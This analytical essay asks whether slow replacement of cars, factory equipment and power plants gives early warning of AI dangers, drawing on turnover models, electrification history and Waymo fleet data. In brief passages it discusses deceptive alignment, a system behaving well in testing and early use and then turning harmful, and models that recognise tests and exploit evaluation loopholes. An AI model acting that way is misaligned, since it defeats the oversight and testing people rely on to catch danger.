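# Physical capital turnover as a source of warning time for AI risks

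## Why might slow replacement of equipment give warning of AI risks?

Physical capital turnover is the replacement of old equipment with new. A capital stock is all the equipment of one kind in use at a given time, such as every registered car in a country. Service life is the time between a unit's installation and its retirement. Cars, factory machines, transformers and hospital scanners stay in service for years or decades. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) put the average age of American cars and light trucks at almost 13 years. Software can change much faster. When an AI company updates a model on its own servers, everyone who uses it can have the new version within a day.

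The difference matters for AI safety because some of the ways in which AI could kill people or cause wide damage run through machines. A driving system cannot take over a car that has no cameras and no computer-controlled steering. Somebody has to buy a different car first. If people replace such machines slowly, the dangerous uses of AI that depend on them should spread slowly too, and there may be time to notice trouble. Written out as premises, the argument goes like this:

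1. Some dangerous uses of AI need new equipment. What bears on this is how much AI can do with equipment already in service, either through a software change sent by network (an over-the-air update) or through added parts (a retrofit), and how many serious risks involve no machinery beyond ordinary computers.
2. Owners replace equipment slowly. Retirement records for vehicles, factory machinery, grid equipment and medical devices bear on this directly, and so do estimates of how fast an industry run largely by AI could build the replacements.
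3. The first units reveal problems while few are in service. The incident records of early deployments, driverless cars above all, are the evidence here.
4. Institutions can act before the rest follow. The test is how long regulators and manufacturers take to respond to a known fault, set against the length of the delay.

If all four premises hold for a given danger, slow turnover gives people warning of it. The argument fails for that danger if even one is false. A premise that holds for driverless lorries may fail for hospital software, so each danger has to be assessed separately. The argument also assumes that old equipment is harmless while it stays in use. That is far from obvious for old industrial computers on a network, and can be checked against the security record of such systems.

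### Embodied and disembodied technology

A technology is embodied if it spreads only when people install new equipment that contains it. For example, an airline has to buy a more efficient jet engine to get the fuel savings. Disembodied technology, such as a method, a piece of knowledge or a program for existing machines, needs no new equipment. A better way of scheduling flights can reach an airline's whole fleet as soon as its planners adopt it.

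AI is hard to classify as embodied or not, because the same model can be either. A hospital can use a chatbot through the browser on a ten-year-old office computer, but it needs a surgical robot before the same model can control one. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a particular task requires anything that a particular machine lacks than to ask whether AI in general is embodied.

Whether new software requires new equipment can also change during a machine's life. A car built with cameras and computer-controlled steering may receive its driving software years later. For the car's owner, that software is disembodied, because they have already paid for the hardware. Data centres are also equipment that has to be built, but each one serves many users at once, and none of them has to replace anything when the operator installs new chips.

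### Delay and warning

Deployment lag is the time between AI becoming able to do a task and doing it at scale. Warning time is only the part of that lag between the first recognisable evidence of a danger and serious harm. The two are easy to confuse, and confusing them makes the argument from slow turnover look stronger than it is.

Suppose an AI control system takes twenty years to spread through a country's power stations, and a defect first becomes visible in year eighteen and causes a major blackout in year nineteen. The warning time is one year, even though the system spreads slowly. A product that spreads in four years but fails visibly in its second month could easily give people more time to act.

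A delay is useful while some new machines are in service but most of the stock is still old, because people can see the new ones fail before they are widespread. Slow turnover tends to produce such a period, which is probably its main advantage, but a ban or a long approval queue may not. If a government keeps a type of AI machine off the market for ten years and then allows it everywhere at once, nobody will have seen one fail in service during that time. Even when some machines are in service early, the delay gives warning only if someone collects reports of the failures, recognizes a pattern and has the authority to respond.

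The second International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes an "evidence dilemma" (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A slow rollout would ease the dilemma by letting evidence build up before most people faced the risk. The report also says that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected until release. If tests miss more, more of the evidence has to come from the first years of actual use.

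### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a well-known case for expecting slow change. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and distinguish four things that people tend to lump together as "AI progress". Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products and applications that use them. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use the technology, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises.

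Narayanan and Kapoor argue that progress is slowed at each stage. Computing costs can hold back invention, as can researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. Innovation slows where mistakes have serious consequences. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved through a loop of practice, data and better software, but AlphaZero needed a few hours and the cars needed more than two decades, because safety limited how far developers could scale up each round. Adoption and diffusion then take time because people have to change their habits, firms have to change their structure, and sometimes new laws are needed.

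The argument is meant to hold however fast methods improve, so the rapid improvement of AI models since the essay appeared does not refute it. Fast adoption in tasks where errors have grave consequences would count against it, because Narayanan and Kapoor predict that slow diffusion will remain the norm for those tasks.

Part of their evidence is a list of about 50 applications that predict how individual people will behave or fare, and are used to make decisions about them in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most of these still rely on decades-old statistical techniques, chiefly regression, and they found none that used transformers, the design behind today's language models. They think safety is a major reason for this, and cite as a cautionary example a sepsis prediction tool made by Epic, a hospital software company. The tool looked accurate when the company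 validated it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so its accuracy in testing came partly from diagnoses physicians had already made.

The sepsis tool is a fair example of early use revealing what testing had missed. But it does not show the effect of slow equipment replacement, because hospitals could run it on the computers they already had. No replacement cycle kept the number of exposed patients small. The same is true of most of the other examples listed. A criminal risk score runs on an ordinary office computer, so old hardware is not what keeps transformers out of that work.

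The claim about equipment therefore needs its own argument. The limits in the essay are mainly matters of safety, organisation and regulation. Capital turnover is a narrower cause of delay that affects fewer uses of AI, but where it applies, it would persist even if regulators approved everything and every firm wanted to buy. These causes also overlap. If a hospital waits six years for a regulator while its old scanner wears out, the scanner does not account for all six years of delay.

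First use of a technology can evidently spread very fast when people don't have to buy equipment for it, even if deeper changes in how they work take much longer. About 40 percent of American adults took up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this comparison, partly because most people used generative AI so little that it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours in August 2024, and partly because a personal computer was expensive. But that expense is relevant to warning time, because most users of generative AI already owned the machine they needed, while computer buyers in the 1980s had to acquire one. By February 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week.

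Narayanan and Kapoor also make a claim close to the premise that early units reveal problems. They argue that an AI system would have to perform reliably in less critical settings long before anyone gave it consequential decisions, and that one that took its instructions too literally would fail there. The obvious objection is deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share its developers' aims during testing or early deployment and turns harmful once it has enough power. A deceptive system could run without fault on the first thousand machines, leaving its owners uninformed or misled about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and expect AI itself to help detect it. If they are wrong, a long service life for the old equipment gives little useful warning.

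Their analysis also excludes military AI and treats deliberate misuse separately from accidents. They concede that regulation would be harder if adoption became too fast for regulators to intervene in time, but as of April 2025 they had seen no such case in consequential tasks.

### The electrification of factories

Narayanan and Kapoor support their argument with the work of the economic historian Paul David, who studied why electric power took so long to raise productivity. The gains did not show up in the statistics until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station opened. The case is useful because equipment and organisation both delayed the gains, and because historians have worked out in some detail how.

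Before electricity, most factories ran on a single steam engine or water wheel. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine or wheel turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling along the full length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day, however few machines were working, and if the engine broke down, the factory could stop.

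The first electric motors changed factories very little. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms through shafts and pulleys. A later arrangement, group drive, gave each cluster of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, and owners often added these motors to their existing equipment. The large gains came with unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Factories no longer needed walls strong enough to support heavy overhead shafts, so builders could put up light, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order that materials moved through them.

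David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, argue that factories electrified slowly before the 1920s largely because it was unprofitable to replace serviceable plants built around steam and water power. Electricity supplied just over half of the power used in American manufacturing in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. Over that decade, output relative to combined inputs of labour and capital grew by more than 5 percent a year, after some three decades of growth below 1 percent a year. Devine notes that some older plants kept turning their line shafts with electric motors until the 1960s.

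Serviceable old plant only partly explains the delay. David and Wright also point to the price of electricity, which fell substantially in real terms from about 1914 to 1917, and to wages, which after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to other prices than a decade earlier, as mass immigration from Europe ended. Managers also had to learn by experiment how to run the new kind of factory. The old plant and this lack of experience probably reinforced each other. A firm could hardly try the new layout in a building designed around a shaft, and it had little reason to abandon the building until other firms had shown that the layout was profitable. This history doesn't show how much of the 40-year delay was due to equipment alone.

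Electrification is decent evidence that owners keep old equipment when it still works. It is much weaker evidence that slow replacement gives warning, because the delay held back a gain in productivity, and the history has little to do with people using the time to watch for harm. Factory owners had to rebuild to get the full benefit of electricity, but they could attach a motor to the old system decades earlier, as at Taftville. A dangerous use of AI might need only a similar addition to existing equipment.

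The opposing view is that the worst risks may not depend on equipment that is slow to replace. Cyberattacks, mass manipulation and the loss of human control over AI systems could all happen through existing computers, networks and people, however long the world's cars and factories last.

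## How is the delay calculated?

A first estimate requires the number of units in service, the number sold each year and an assumption about which old units retire. In the United States, for example, S&P Global Mobility counted 289 million cars and light trucks, and Americans register about 16 million new ones a year.

The calculation assumes that from today every new vehicle carries some AI system, that nobody can add the system to an older vehicle, and that both sales and the total stock stay constant. Because the stock is constant, each sale replaces one retired vehicle. Constant sales are a fair assumption for now, since Mobility Global's *U.S. Vehicle Sales Unlikely to Regain Pre-Pandemic Levels This Decade* (2026) puts that year's sales at 16.1 million.

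The simplest assumption about retirement is constant yearly replacement. Owners scrap the same fraction r of the stock every year, and a new vehicle is as likely to go as an old one. Here r is 16/289, or about 5.5 percent. The vehicles without the AI system dwindle by that proportion each year, so after t years the share of the stock that has it is

1 − exp(−rt)

This share reaches 50 percent after about 12.5 years and 95 percent after about 54 years. It rises slowly near the end because most of the vehicles owners scrap by then already have the system, so replacing them doesn't increase the share.

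The opposite assumption is that every vehicle lasts exactly L years, where L is 289/16, or about 18. Owners always scrap the oldest vehicles, and the share with the AI system after t years is t/L until it reaches 100 percent. It passes 50 percent after 9 years and 95 percent after 17.

The scrappage rate is too low a value for r when the stock is growing, because new vehicles that enlarge the stock reduce the share of old ones just as replacements do. S&P Global Mobility puts scrappage at 4.5 percent, or about 13 million vehicles a year, and the other 3 million sales enlarge the stock. The number of old vehicles falls more slowly than their share. With 4.5 percent scrapped each year, half of today's vehicles would still be on the road after about 15 years.

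### Real retirement

Owners rarely scrap young cars, except after crashes, but the scrappage rate rises as cars age. *Vehicle Survivability and Travel Mileage Schedules* (Lu, 2006), a report for the American road safety regulator, estimated survival rates from registrations between 1977 and 2002. About 94 percent of cars were still in use after 5 years, 79 percent after 10, 33 percent after 15 and 9 percent after 20. Fewer than 1 percent of one-year-old cars went out of use within a year, compared with about a fifth of 15-year-old cars.

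This pattern falls between the two simple assumptions. Under constant replacement, too many young cars are scrapped and some very old ones survive almost indefinitely, while under a fixed life no car is scrapped early or outlasts the limit. The current average vehicle age is 12.8 years, between the 18 years implied by constant replacement and the 9 implied by a fixed life. *Vehicles Keep Rolling Along* (Vasilash, 2026) reports Experian figures showing that 81.5 percent of American light vehicles belong to the last 20 model years, compared with 67 percent under constant replacement and 100 percent under a fixed life.

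The vehicles Lu studied did not last as long as today's, but stretching the survival curves to an average life of 18 years gives a rough estimate for the vehicles now in use.

| Retirement assumption | Years to 50 percent of stock | Years to 95 percent of stock |
|---|---|---|
| Constant yearly replacement | 12.5 | 54 |
| Fixed service life of 18 years | 9 | 17 |
| Lu's curve for cars, stretched | 9.5 | 24 |
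| Lu's curve for light trucks, stretched | 10 | 32 |

The stretched truck curve implies that 81 percent of vehicles are at most 20 years old, almost exactly the Experian figure, so it is probably the better guide. Light trucks, which include SUVs and pickups, now make up about two thirds of the stock.

Service lives have also been getting longer. *Vehicle Lifetime and Scrappage Behavior* (Bento, Roth and Zuo, 2018) found that the average lifetime of an American car rose from 12.2 years in the 1970s to 15.6 in the 2000s. *Trends in scrappage and survival of U.S. light-duty vehicles* (Greene and Leard, 2024) found that by 2020 the median expected lifetime was about 17 years for cars, 20 for SUVs and vans, and 25 for pickups. If this continues, all the estimates in the table are somewhat too short.

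Long service lives also make mistakes slow to remove. Keith, Houston and Naumov (2019), in *Vehicle fleet turnover and the future of fuel economy*, calculated that freezing American fuel-economy standards from 2020 to 2026 would raise the fleet's fuel use until 2040 and beyond, because the less efficient vehicles sold in those years would stay on the road. Similarly, if regulators banned a dangerous piece of AI hardware from new vehicles after six years of sales, the units already sold would remain in use unless somebody recalled or disabled them.

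### The rise in new sales

The choice of retirement assumption mainly affects the end of the process. After three years, the share is 15 percent under constant replacement and 17 percent under a fixed life. The early years matter most for warning time, and turnover in those years is not very slow. If every new vehicle carried the AI system from the start, 16 million vehicles would have it after one year, and a tenth of the stock would have it in under two years.

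New technology seldom enters every new unit at once, though. Manufacturers introduce it model by model, and buyers may not want to pay for it. If its share of new sales climbs steadily from zero to 100 percent over an illustrative ten years, it reaches a tenth of the stock after about six years. It reaches half after 14 years with a fixed service life or 18 with constant replacement, both roughly five years later than in the simple model.

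Most of the early delay in this example comes from the slow rise in sales, which depends on factors such as price, safety approval and the time manufacturers need to redesign their models. Any of these could change without old cars wearing out sooner. Turnover adds a further lag because a product's share of sales always runs ahead of its share of the stock. For example, even if electric cars made up half of American sales in 2030, they might be only 10 percent of the vehicles on the road that year (Woody et al., 2024).

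Energy researchers model the two delays separately. *From Here to Efficiency* follows the savings from more efficient vehicles for more than 20 years, using one model for how the technology enters new sales and another for how new vehicles replace old ones. An estimate for AI equipment should also model the delays separately, or it will overstate the delay caused by turnover.

### Share of stock and share of use

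A small share of the stock can do a large share of the work. If a fraction f of units is used k times as much as each of the others, its share of total use is

kf / (kf + 1 − f)

For example, suppose 5 percent of cars are driverless taxis, and each covers five times as many miles as an ordinary car. For every 100 cars, the 5 taxis cover as many miles as 25 ordinary cars would, and the other 95 cars are ordinary. The taxis therefore cover 25/120, or about 21 percent, of all miles. Someone who looked only at registrations would think the technology was still marginal.

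A milder version of this happens with ordinary cars, because people drive newer ones more. Lu estimates that a car covers about 14,200 miles in its first year and 7,500 in its twentieth. If sales were constant, cars sold in the last seven years would make up 52 percent of the stock but 58 percent of the miles driven.

Whether to use the share of miles or the share of cars depends on the danger. Crashes happen while vehicles are moving, so miles are the better measure of exposure to a bad driving system. The harm from a remote attack that disabled every connected car would depend more on the number of cars, including those parked at home. A taxi that drives all day will also reveal a common fault sooner than a car that is usually parked. Heavy use helps less with a fault that appears only after years of wear or under rare conditions.

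### When owners scrap a machine that still works

Service life is partly an economic choice, although the calculations above treat it as fixed by the equipment. An owner minimises costs by scrapping a working machine when its running cost per unit of output exceeds the running cost plus purchase cost per unit of a new one. The price originally paid for the old machine is irrelevant, because scrapping it won't bring the money back.

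Climate researchers have long had to consider this rule, because power stations and factories built decades ago still produce emissions. *Capital cycles and the timing of climate change policy* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2002) explains why inefficient plants survive by comparing an old plant with a new one that sells the same product at the same price. The old plant has to cover only its running costs, while the new one also has to cover its capital cost.

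Replacing a working plant saves money only if the old plant's running cost is higher than the new plant's full cost. If capital is a fraction c of that full cost, the new plant's running cost is the remaining 1 − c, so the new plant must cut running costs by more than the fraction c. Capital is about a third of the full cost of a gas-fired generating unit, so a replacement has to cut running costs by about 30 percent. For coal, capital is about two thirds of the full cost, so a replacement has to cut running costs by over 60 percent, which new plants rarely achieve.

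Lempert and colleagues also interviewed managers at nine large American firms and found that a plant's rated lifetime had little influence on when they closed it. The managers mostly built new plants to meet new demand, and often kept the old ones. One said that, from an engineer's point of view, equipment designed to last 15 years could last forever. The study also cites an estimate that even a more competitive electricity market would force only 20 of 886 American coal plants to close because of their high costs.

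The interviews covered only nine firms and left out consumers and transport. The study is still a useful precedent for AI, although the slow turnover that hinders efforts to cut emissions might offer some protection against dangerous machines. Lempert and colleagues also review census data showing that investment at individual plants comes in bursts, once the gap between the equipment a firm has and the equipment it wants becomes large. A smooth national curve can therefore hide sudden changes in particular firms or industries, and it is a poor guide to how much warning those firms or industries will have.

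The replacement rule weakens the argument from slow turnover if AI makes new machines much cheaper to run. In an invented example, the driver's pay is 40 percent of the running cost of an existing lorry, and the purchase price is 25 percent of the full cost of a driverless one. The owner then saves money by scrapping the old lorry at once, however many years it has left. The saving grows if the driverless lorry can work through the night, because its purchase price is spread over more miles. Lempert and colleagues describe something similar in the cement industry, where the larger output of new plants gives firms a reason to close old ones.

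Studies of car owners give some idea of the size of this effect. Bento and colleagues estimated that a 10 percent rise in vehicle prices reduces scrappage by about 4 percent. Jacobsen and van Benthem, in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, put the reduction at about 7 percent. If better AI vehicles halved the value of old cars and the same relationships held, the scrappage rate would rise from 4.5 percent to between 6 and 7 percent a year, and half of the old cars would be gone in about 10 to 12 years instead of 15. This is only a rough indication, because the estimates are based on much smaller price changes. It suggests that even a large loss of value would shorten the delay by years without removing it, at least for private cars. Firms that pay drivers have a much stronger reason to switch.

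Regulation also affects how long owners keep old equipment. American air pollution law exempted many older power plants from the standards for new ones, which gave their owners a reason to keep them running. Jacobsen and van Benthem found that stricter fuel-economy standards for new cars lead owners to keep used ones longer, which cancels 13 to 23 percent of the expected fuel savings. Safety rules that made AI machines more expensive would probably prolong the life of older equipment in the same way. That might be welcome if the older equipment is safer, but counting the extra years as part of the machines' natural lifespan would be a mistake, because they would depend on the rules.

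### Capital built for one task

Economists use vintage models to help explain why old technology stays in use. These models group machines by the year they were built, and each group keeps the technology of its year while newer groups improve. Real plants are a little more flexible, because owners upgrade them. Lempert and colleagues describe a DuPont plant in Virginia that opened in 1929 to make acetate fibre and was still running 72 years later, with different products and newer boilers. But its old layout required more operators and maintenance than a simpler plant would.

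The other idea is putty-clay capital, which the economist Leif Johansen introduced in 1959 and Robert Solow later developed. Before investing, a firm can spend its money on any kind of machine, so its capital is like putty. Once the firm has built a machine, that capital is like hardened clay, and the firm cannot turn it into something else. For example, a bank can move money from diesel lorries to surgical robots in an afternoon, but nobody can turn existing lorries into robots.

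Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, apply this idea to a future in which AI can do all human work. In their basic model, capital moves freely between tasks, so automation raises output immediately. They then consider a version in which each piece of capital serves only one task, and investors can build it only after AI can do that task. If automation advances steadily, this restriction makes no difference, because investors gradually build the small amount of new capital needed.

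If AI instead suddenly becomes able to do many new tasks, the capital for them does not exist yet, so people keep doing the work even though machines could do it in principle. The return on the missing capital is very high, so all new investment goes into it. At first the new capital competes directly with workers and pushes wages down. Once it has taken over the newly automated tasks, wages start to recover. Investment spreads to other kinds of capital again only when this extra return has disappeared.

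Korinek and Suh describe a deployment lag that differs from the one in the stock model. Their delay lasts until investors have built enough new capital, regardless of whether old capital has worn out, and the high return speeds up the building. Their main example is computing power, not vehicles or factory machines. Their model does not estimate the delay in years, though they note that the adjustment may take a long time.

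For AI machinery, the weakest assumption in the calculation is that sales stay constant. This is reasonable when a new car is only slightly better than an old one. But if AI made new machines far more profitable, buyers would want more than 16 million a year, and the delay would depend on how quickly factories could expand.

AI will also change during the delay. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the length of the (mostly software) tasks that AI models can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. An 18-year service life would contain 60 such doublings, which would multiply task length by about a billion billion. There is no good reason to expect the trend to last that long, but even at a tenth of that pace, task length would double six times, a 64-fold increase, before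 the last of today's vehicles retired. By then, evidence from the first AI machines might be a poor guide to the models running in the latest ones.

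## How slowly does AI reach the roads?

If current forecasts are right, a new safety feature takes roughly 40 years to reach nearly every American car. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) covers a dozen such features, from rear cameras to systems that steer and brake. The institute, which American motor insurers fund, has published these forecasts since 2012. These features are a good precedent for AI driving systems because they too need sensors or controls that most older cars lack, though several contain little that anyone would now call AI.

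### How the fleet studies work

For every make, series and model year, the institute recorded whether a feature was standard, optional or unavailable. It then matched these records to S&P Global's registration counts for 1976 to 2023. Each of the recent counts covers 40 model years, which include at least 95 percent of the fleet.

A registration record doesn't show whether the buyer paid for an optional feature. Thirteen manufacturers had supplied identification numbers that did show this, and the institute estimated the rest using regressions on model year, size, class and price. In 2023 automatic emergency braking, which stops the car if the driver fails to react to an obstacle, was standard on 20.6 percent of registered vehicles and optional on another 15.7 percent. Only 27.5 percent had it, so fewer than half of the buyers who could choose it did.

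The institute first forecasts the fleet. To project new registrations, it averages five recent years, excluding 2020 because of the pandemic, and raises the result by 0.7 percent a year, in line with the 30-year trend. To project retirements, it calculates an attrition rate for each year of age, which is the proportion by which registrations of a model year fall as those vehicles go from, say, seven years old to eight. It averages these rates over 30 years of data and lowers them slightly for each new model year because vehicles have been lasting longer.

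A probit model then predicts how many vehicles have the feature:

p = Φ(a + b × calendar year + c × model year)

Here p is the share of vehicles with the feature, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The institute chooses a, b and c to fit past data. The curve is S-shaped, with slow growth at both ends. Calendar year and model year are the only predictors, although the institute also accounted for the legal requirement for rear cameras and a promise by 20 carmakers to fit emergency braking to nearly all new vehicles by September 2022.

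The institute updated its forecasts in May 2025. The National Safety Council, an American safety nonprofit, reports the new figures for 2029. They appear below with the results for 2023 and the 95 percent dates from the 2024 study.

| Feature | First model year | Share of vehicles in 2023 | Forecast for 2029 | Forecast year for 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic stability control | 1995 | 80% (including optional) | not given | 2034 |
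| Rear cameras | 2002 | 57% | 78% | 2040 |
| Rear parking sensors | 1995 | 47% | 68% | 2043 |
| Blind spot monitoring | 2007 | 30% | 56% | 2045 |
| Automatic emergency braking | 2006 | 28% | 55% | 2045 |
| Adaptive cruise control with lane centring | 2014 | 5% | 24% | after 2050 |

### How much of the delay comes from turnover

Stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, is the most useful case because the government made it compulsory on new light vehicles in September 2011. Before then, its spread depended on manufacturers choosing to offer it and buyers choosing to pay for it. Afterwards, practically every new vehicle had it, and almost all of the remaining delay came from turnover. Of the 39 years from its introduction to the 95 percent mark, about 16 fall before the requirement and 23 after it. For rear cameras, compulsory since May 2018, the figures are 16 and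 22 years.

This history also tests the simple retirement models. In an early forecast reported by Automotive Fleet, the institute expected a quarter of registered vehicles to have stability control 16 years after its introduction, or about 2011. From that starting point, the share would have reached 61 percent by 2023 with constant yearly replacement, or 92 percent with a fixed service life of 18 years. The actual share was 80 percent, about midway between the two. The institute expects the rise from 80 to 95 percent to take another 11 years, which fits the stock model's prediction of a slow final stretch.

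Automatic emergency braking spread without a legal requirement, and 17 years after its introduction it was standard on 78 percent of new vehicle series. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires it, with a compliance date of September 2029 for most manufacturers. The institute forecasts that more than half of all registered vehicles will already have some version of it by then.

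Lane centring is the closest of these features to AI driving. Together with adaptive cruise control, it keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one ahead, while the driver remains responsible. In 2023 it was standard on only 23 percent of new series and optional on another 31 percent, so its absence from most new cars held it back more than old cars staying on the road. Its 95 percent date is the least reliable in the table, because the institute had to extrapolate from the very bottom of the curve. Manufacturers could bring that date forward by years if they made the feature standard or later sent the software to cars that already have the hardware.

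So far, more capable systems have appeared first in expensive cars. Moore (2025), in *ADAS and Automated Driving*, describes Drive Pilot, a Mercedes-Benz system that lets the driver look away from the road under specific conditions. In June 2025 it was available on two models with starting prices above $100,000, cost a further $2,500 a year, and worked only on certified roads.

Installed systems are also not always switched on. Moore reports that checks of cars at dealerships found lane departure systems switched on in an average of 51 percent of equipped vehicles in 2018 and 87 percent in 2024. Counting equipped cars in 2018 would have overstated the feature's use by about a factor of two.

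### Have the forecasts held up?

The long-range forecasts have changed little since 2017, and mostly to later dates. Automotive Fleet's *Advanced Car Safety Tech Will Roll Out Gradually* (2017) gives the dates the institute expected at the time. Emergency braking was due to reach 95 percent in 2045, the same year as in the 2024 study. The date for rear cameras has slipped by one year, and those for parking sensors, blind spot monitoring and lane departure warning by two. Stability control has slipped by five, as the early forecast gave it 34 years, which would have meant 2029 instead of 2034.

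Stable forecasts are not necessarily accurate, and none of these dates has arrived. The evidence for short-range accuracy is somewhat better. The 2024 study projected that the share of vehicles with emergency braking would rise from 28 percent in 2023 to 51 percent in 2028, or nearly five percentage points a year. In June 2025 Moore, who works for the institute, used a figure of 32.4 percent, which fits that projection if it refers to 2024.

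The method is much less certain to work for AI driving. The Highway Loss Data Institute tested small changes in attrition and found they had minimal impact, which is reassuring for features that don't change why people scrap their cars, but self-driving could give people a new reason to scrap a car. AI could also keep cars on the road longer. In earlier studies, the institute found that cars with stability control, and Hondas and Subarus with effective crash avoidance, stayed in the fleet longer than similar cars without these features. If AI prevents crashes, cars with it will probably last longer too, including those with an outdated version.

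Lane centring has already produced some of the early evidence that the argument for warning time depends on. According to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, concluded in March 2026 that drivers' overreliance on Ford's hands-free system had contributed to two fatal crashes. The board called for stricter performance standards and better monitoring of drivers. Most American cars still have no lane centring, so there is time to apply such standards to most of the cars that will eventually have it, though the standards may not reach cars already sold with it.

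Slow turnover also delays protection. In 2023 projections summarised by the National Safety Council, Naumann and colleagues estimate that driver assistance could prevent about 249,000 American road deaths between 2021 and 2050 (range 152,000 to 298,000). Even so, they expect yearly deaths to stay relatively stable. The deaths that a faster rollout would have prevented count against any safety benefit of a slow one.

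### A young fleet and an old one

The American scrappage rate barely changed between January 2023, when it was 4.5 percent, and a year later, when it was 4.6 percent, according to Automotive Fleet. S&P Global Mobility puts the average age of passenger cars at 14.5 years and of light trucks at 11.9, because buyers have moved to SUVs and pickups and the remaining cars are ageing. Vehicles also tend to be older in the Northern Plains, the Northwest and parts of the South, so AI equipment that comes only with new vehicles would probably reach those places last.

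More than 110 million American vehicles, nearly 38 percent of the fleet, are between 6 and 14 years old. S&P Global Mobility expects that share to grow to about 40 percent through 2028. Many of these vehicles have a decade of use ahead.

China's cars are much younger on average, because mass car ownership arrived there only in this century. It is partly right to conclude that AI will spread through the Chinese fleet faster, but a low average age can have two causes. Owners may scrap their cars early, or the fleet may have grown so fast that most cars are recent purchases. American battery-electric cars show the effect of growth, with an average age of only 3.7 years, mainly because so few were sold until recently.

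Suppose a country with a growing car fleet scraps 3 percent of its cars each year and buys new ones equal to 8 percent of the fleet. If every new car carries an AI system, the system reaches a tenth of the fleet in about 16 months, compared with 23 months at the American rate of sales, assuming both rates stay constant. It reaches half in under 9 years instead of 12.5. That leaves about a third less time to notice a fault while only a few cars have the system.

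Old cars, however, disappear more slowly. If 3 percent leave the road each year, half are still in use after 23 years, compared with 15 years in the United States. A fast-growing fleet can therefore leave less warning time before new machines spread, while keeping old ones in use for longer. The speed advantage also fades once most households have a car, because sales then depend on replacement, and few cars in a young fleet need replacing.

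### Robotaxis

These calculations don't apply to a company that buys its own cars. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi business, can put a thousand vehicles on a city's streets without anyone there scrapping a car. Chinese operators such as Baidu's Apollo Go build fleets the same way, so the age of China's private cars is a poor guide to how fast these operators can expand.

DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported in October that Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, reported an intermediate target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would require the fleet to double in a little over two months.

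Ridership has also grown quickly, though less quickly in 2026 than before. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. It was giving over 400,000 rides a week in February 2026 and, according to Stumpf, more than half a million a week in October, an increase of roughly a quarter in eight months.

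We need to know how many times further a robotaxi travels than an ordinary car to calculate Waymo's share of American driving with the share-of-use formula. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, according to the state regulator's data, analysed in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Its two main fleets there had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, according to Bloomberg figures in Herger (2026), *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*. That works out at around 60,000 miles per car per year.

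The road death figures that Axios reports imply that vehicles in the United States drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025, or about 11,500 miles per registered vehicle. A Waymo in California therefore travels about five times as far as the average vehicle. The ratio is probably lower in Waymo's newer markets, since California accounts for most of its rides but only about half of its cars.

Waymo has 4,000 of the 289 million cars in America. If each drives five times as far as the average car, Waymo's share of American driving is about 0.007 percent, or one mile in every 14,000. With 20,000 cars, it would be about 0.035 percent.

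The cars are concentrated in a few cities, which the national figure doesn't show. San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix have about two thirds of the fleet. A fault that appeared only in snow or on rural roads might not show up for a long time, however many miles the cars covered in those cities. A fault that stopped every car at once could block streets in San Francisco even while the cars were a negligible share of the national total.

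In the third quarter, 47.9 percent of Waymo's Californian mileage also had no rider aboard, up from 41.1 percent in the previous quarter. Empty miles still expose other road users to danger, but they provide no transport. Counting only the miles with a rider, a Waymo drives about as much as three ordinary cars, instead of five.

### What limits the robotaxi fleets

Vehicle supply seems to be a weak limit at the present scale. The 16,000 cars that Waymo wants to add by the end of 2027 are fewer than one in a thousand of the new vehicles Americans will buy in that time. Stumpf reports that Hyundai has spoken of building "tens of thousands" of its Ioniq 5 for Waymo, and the Chinese maker Zeekr supplies a second model.

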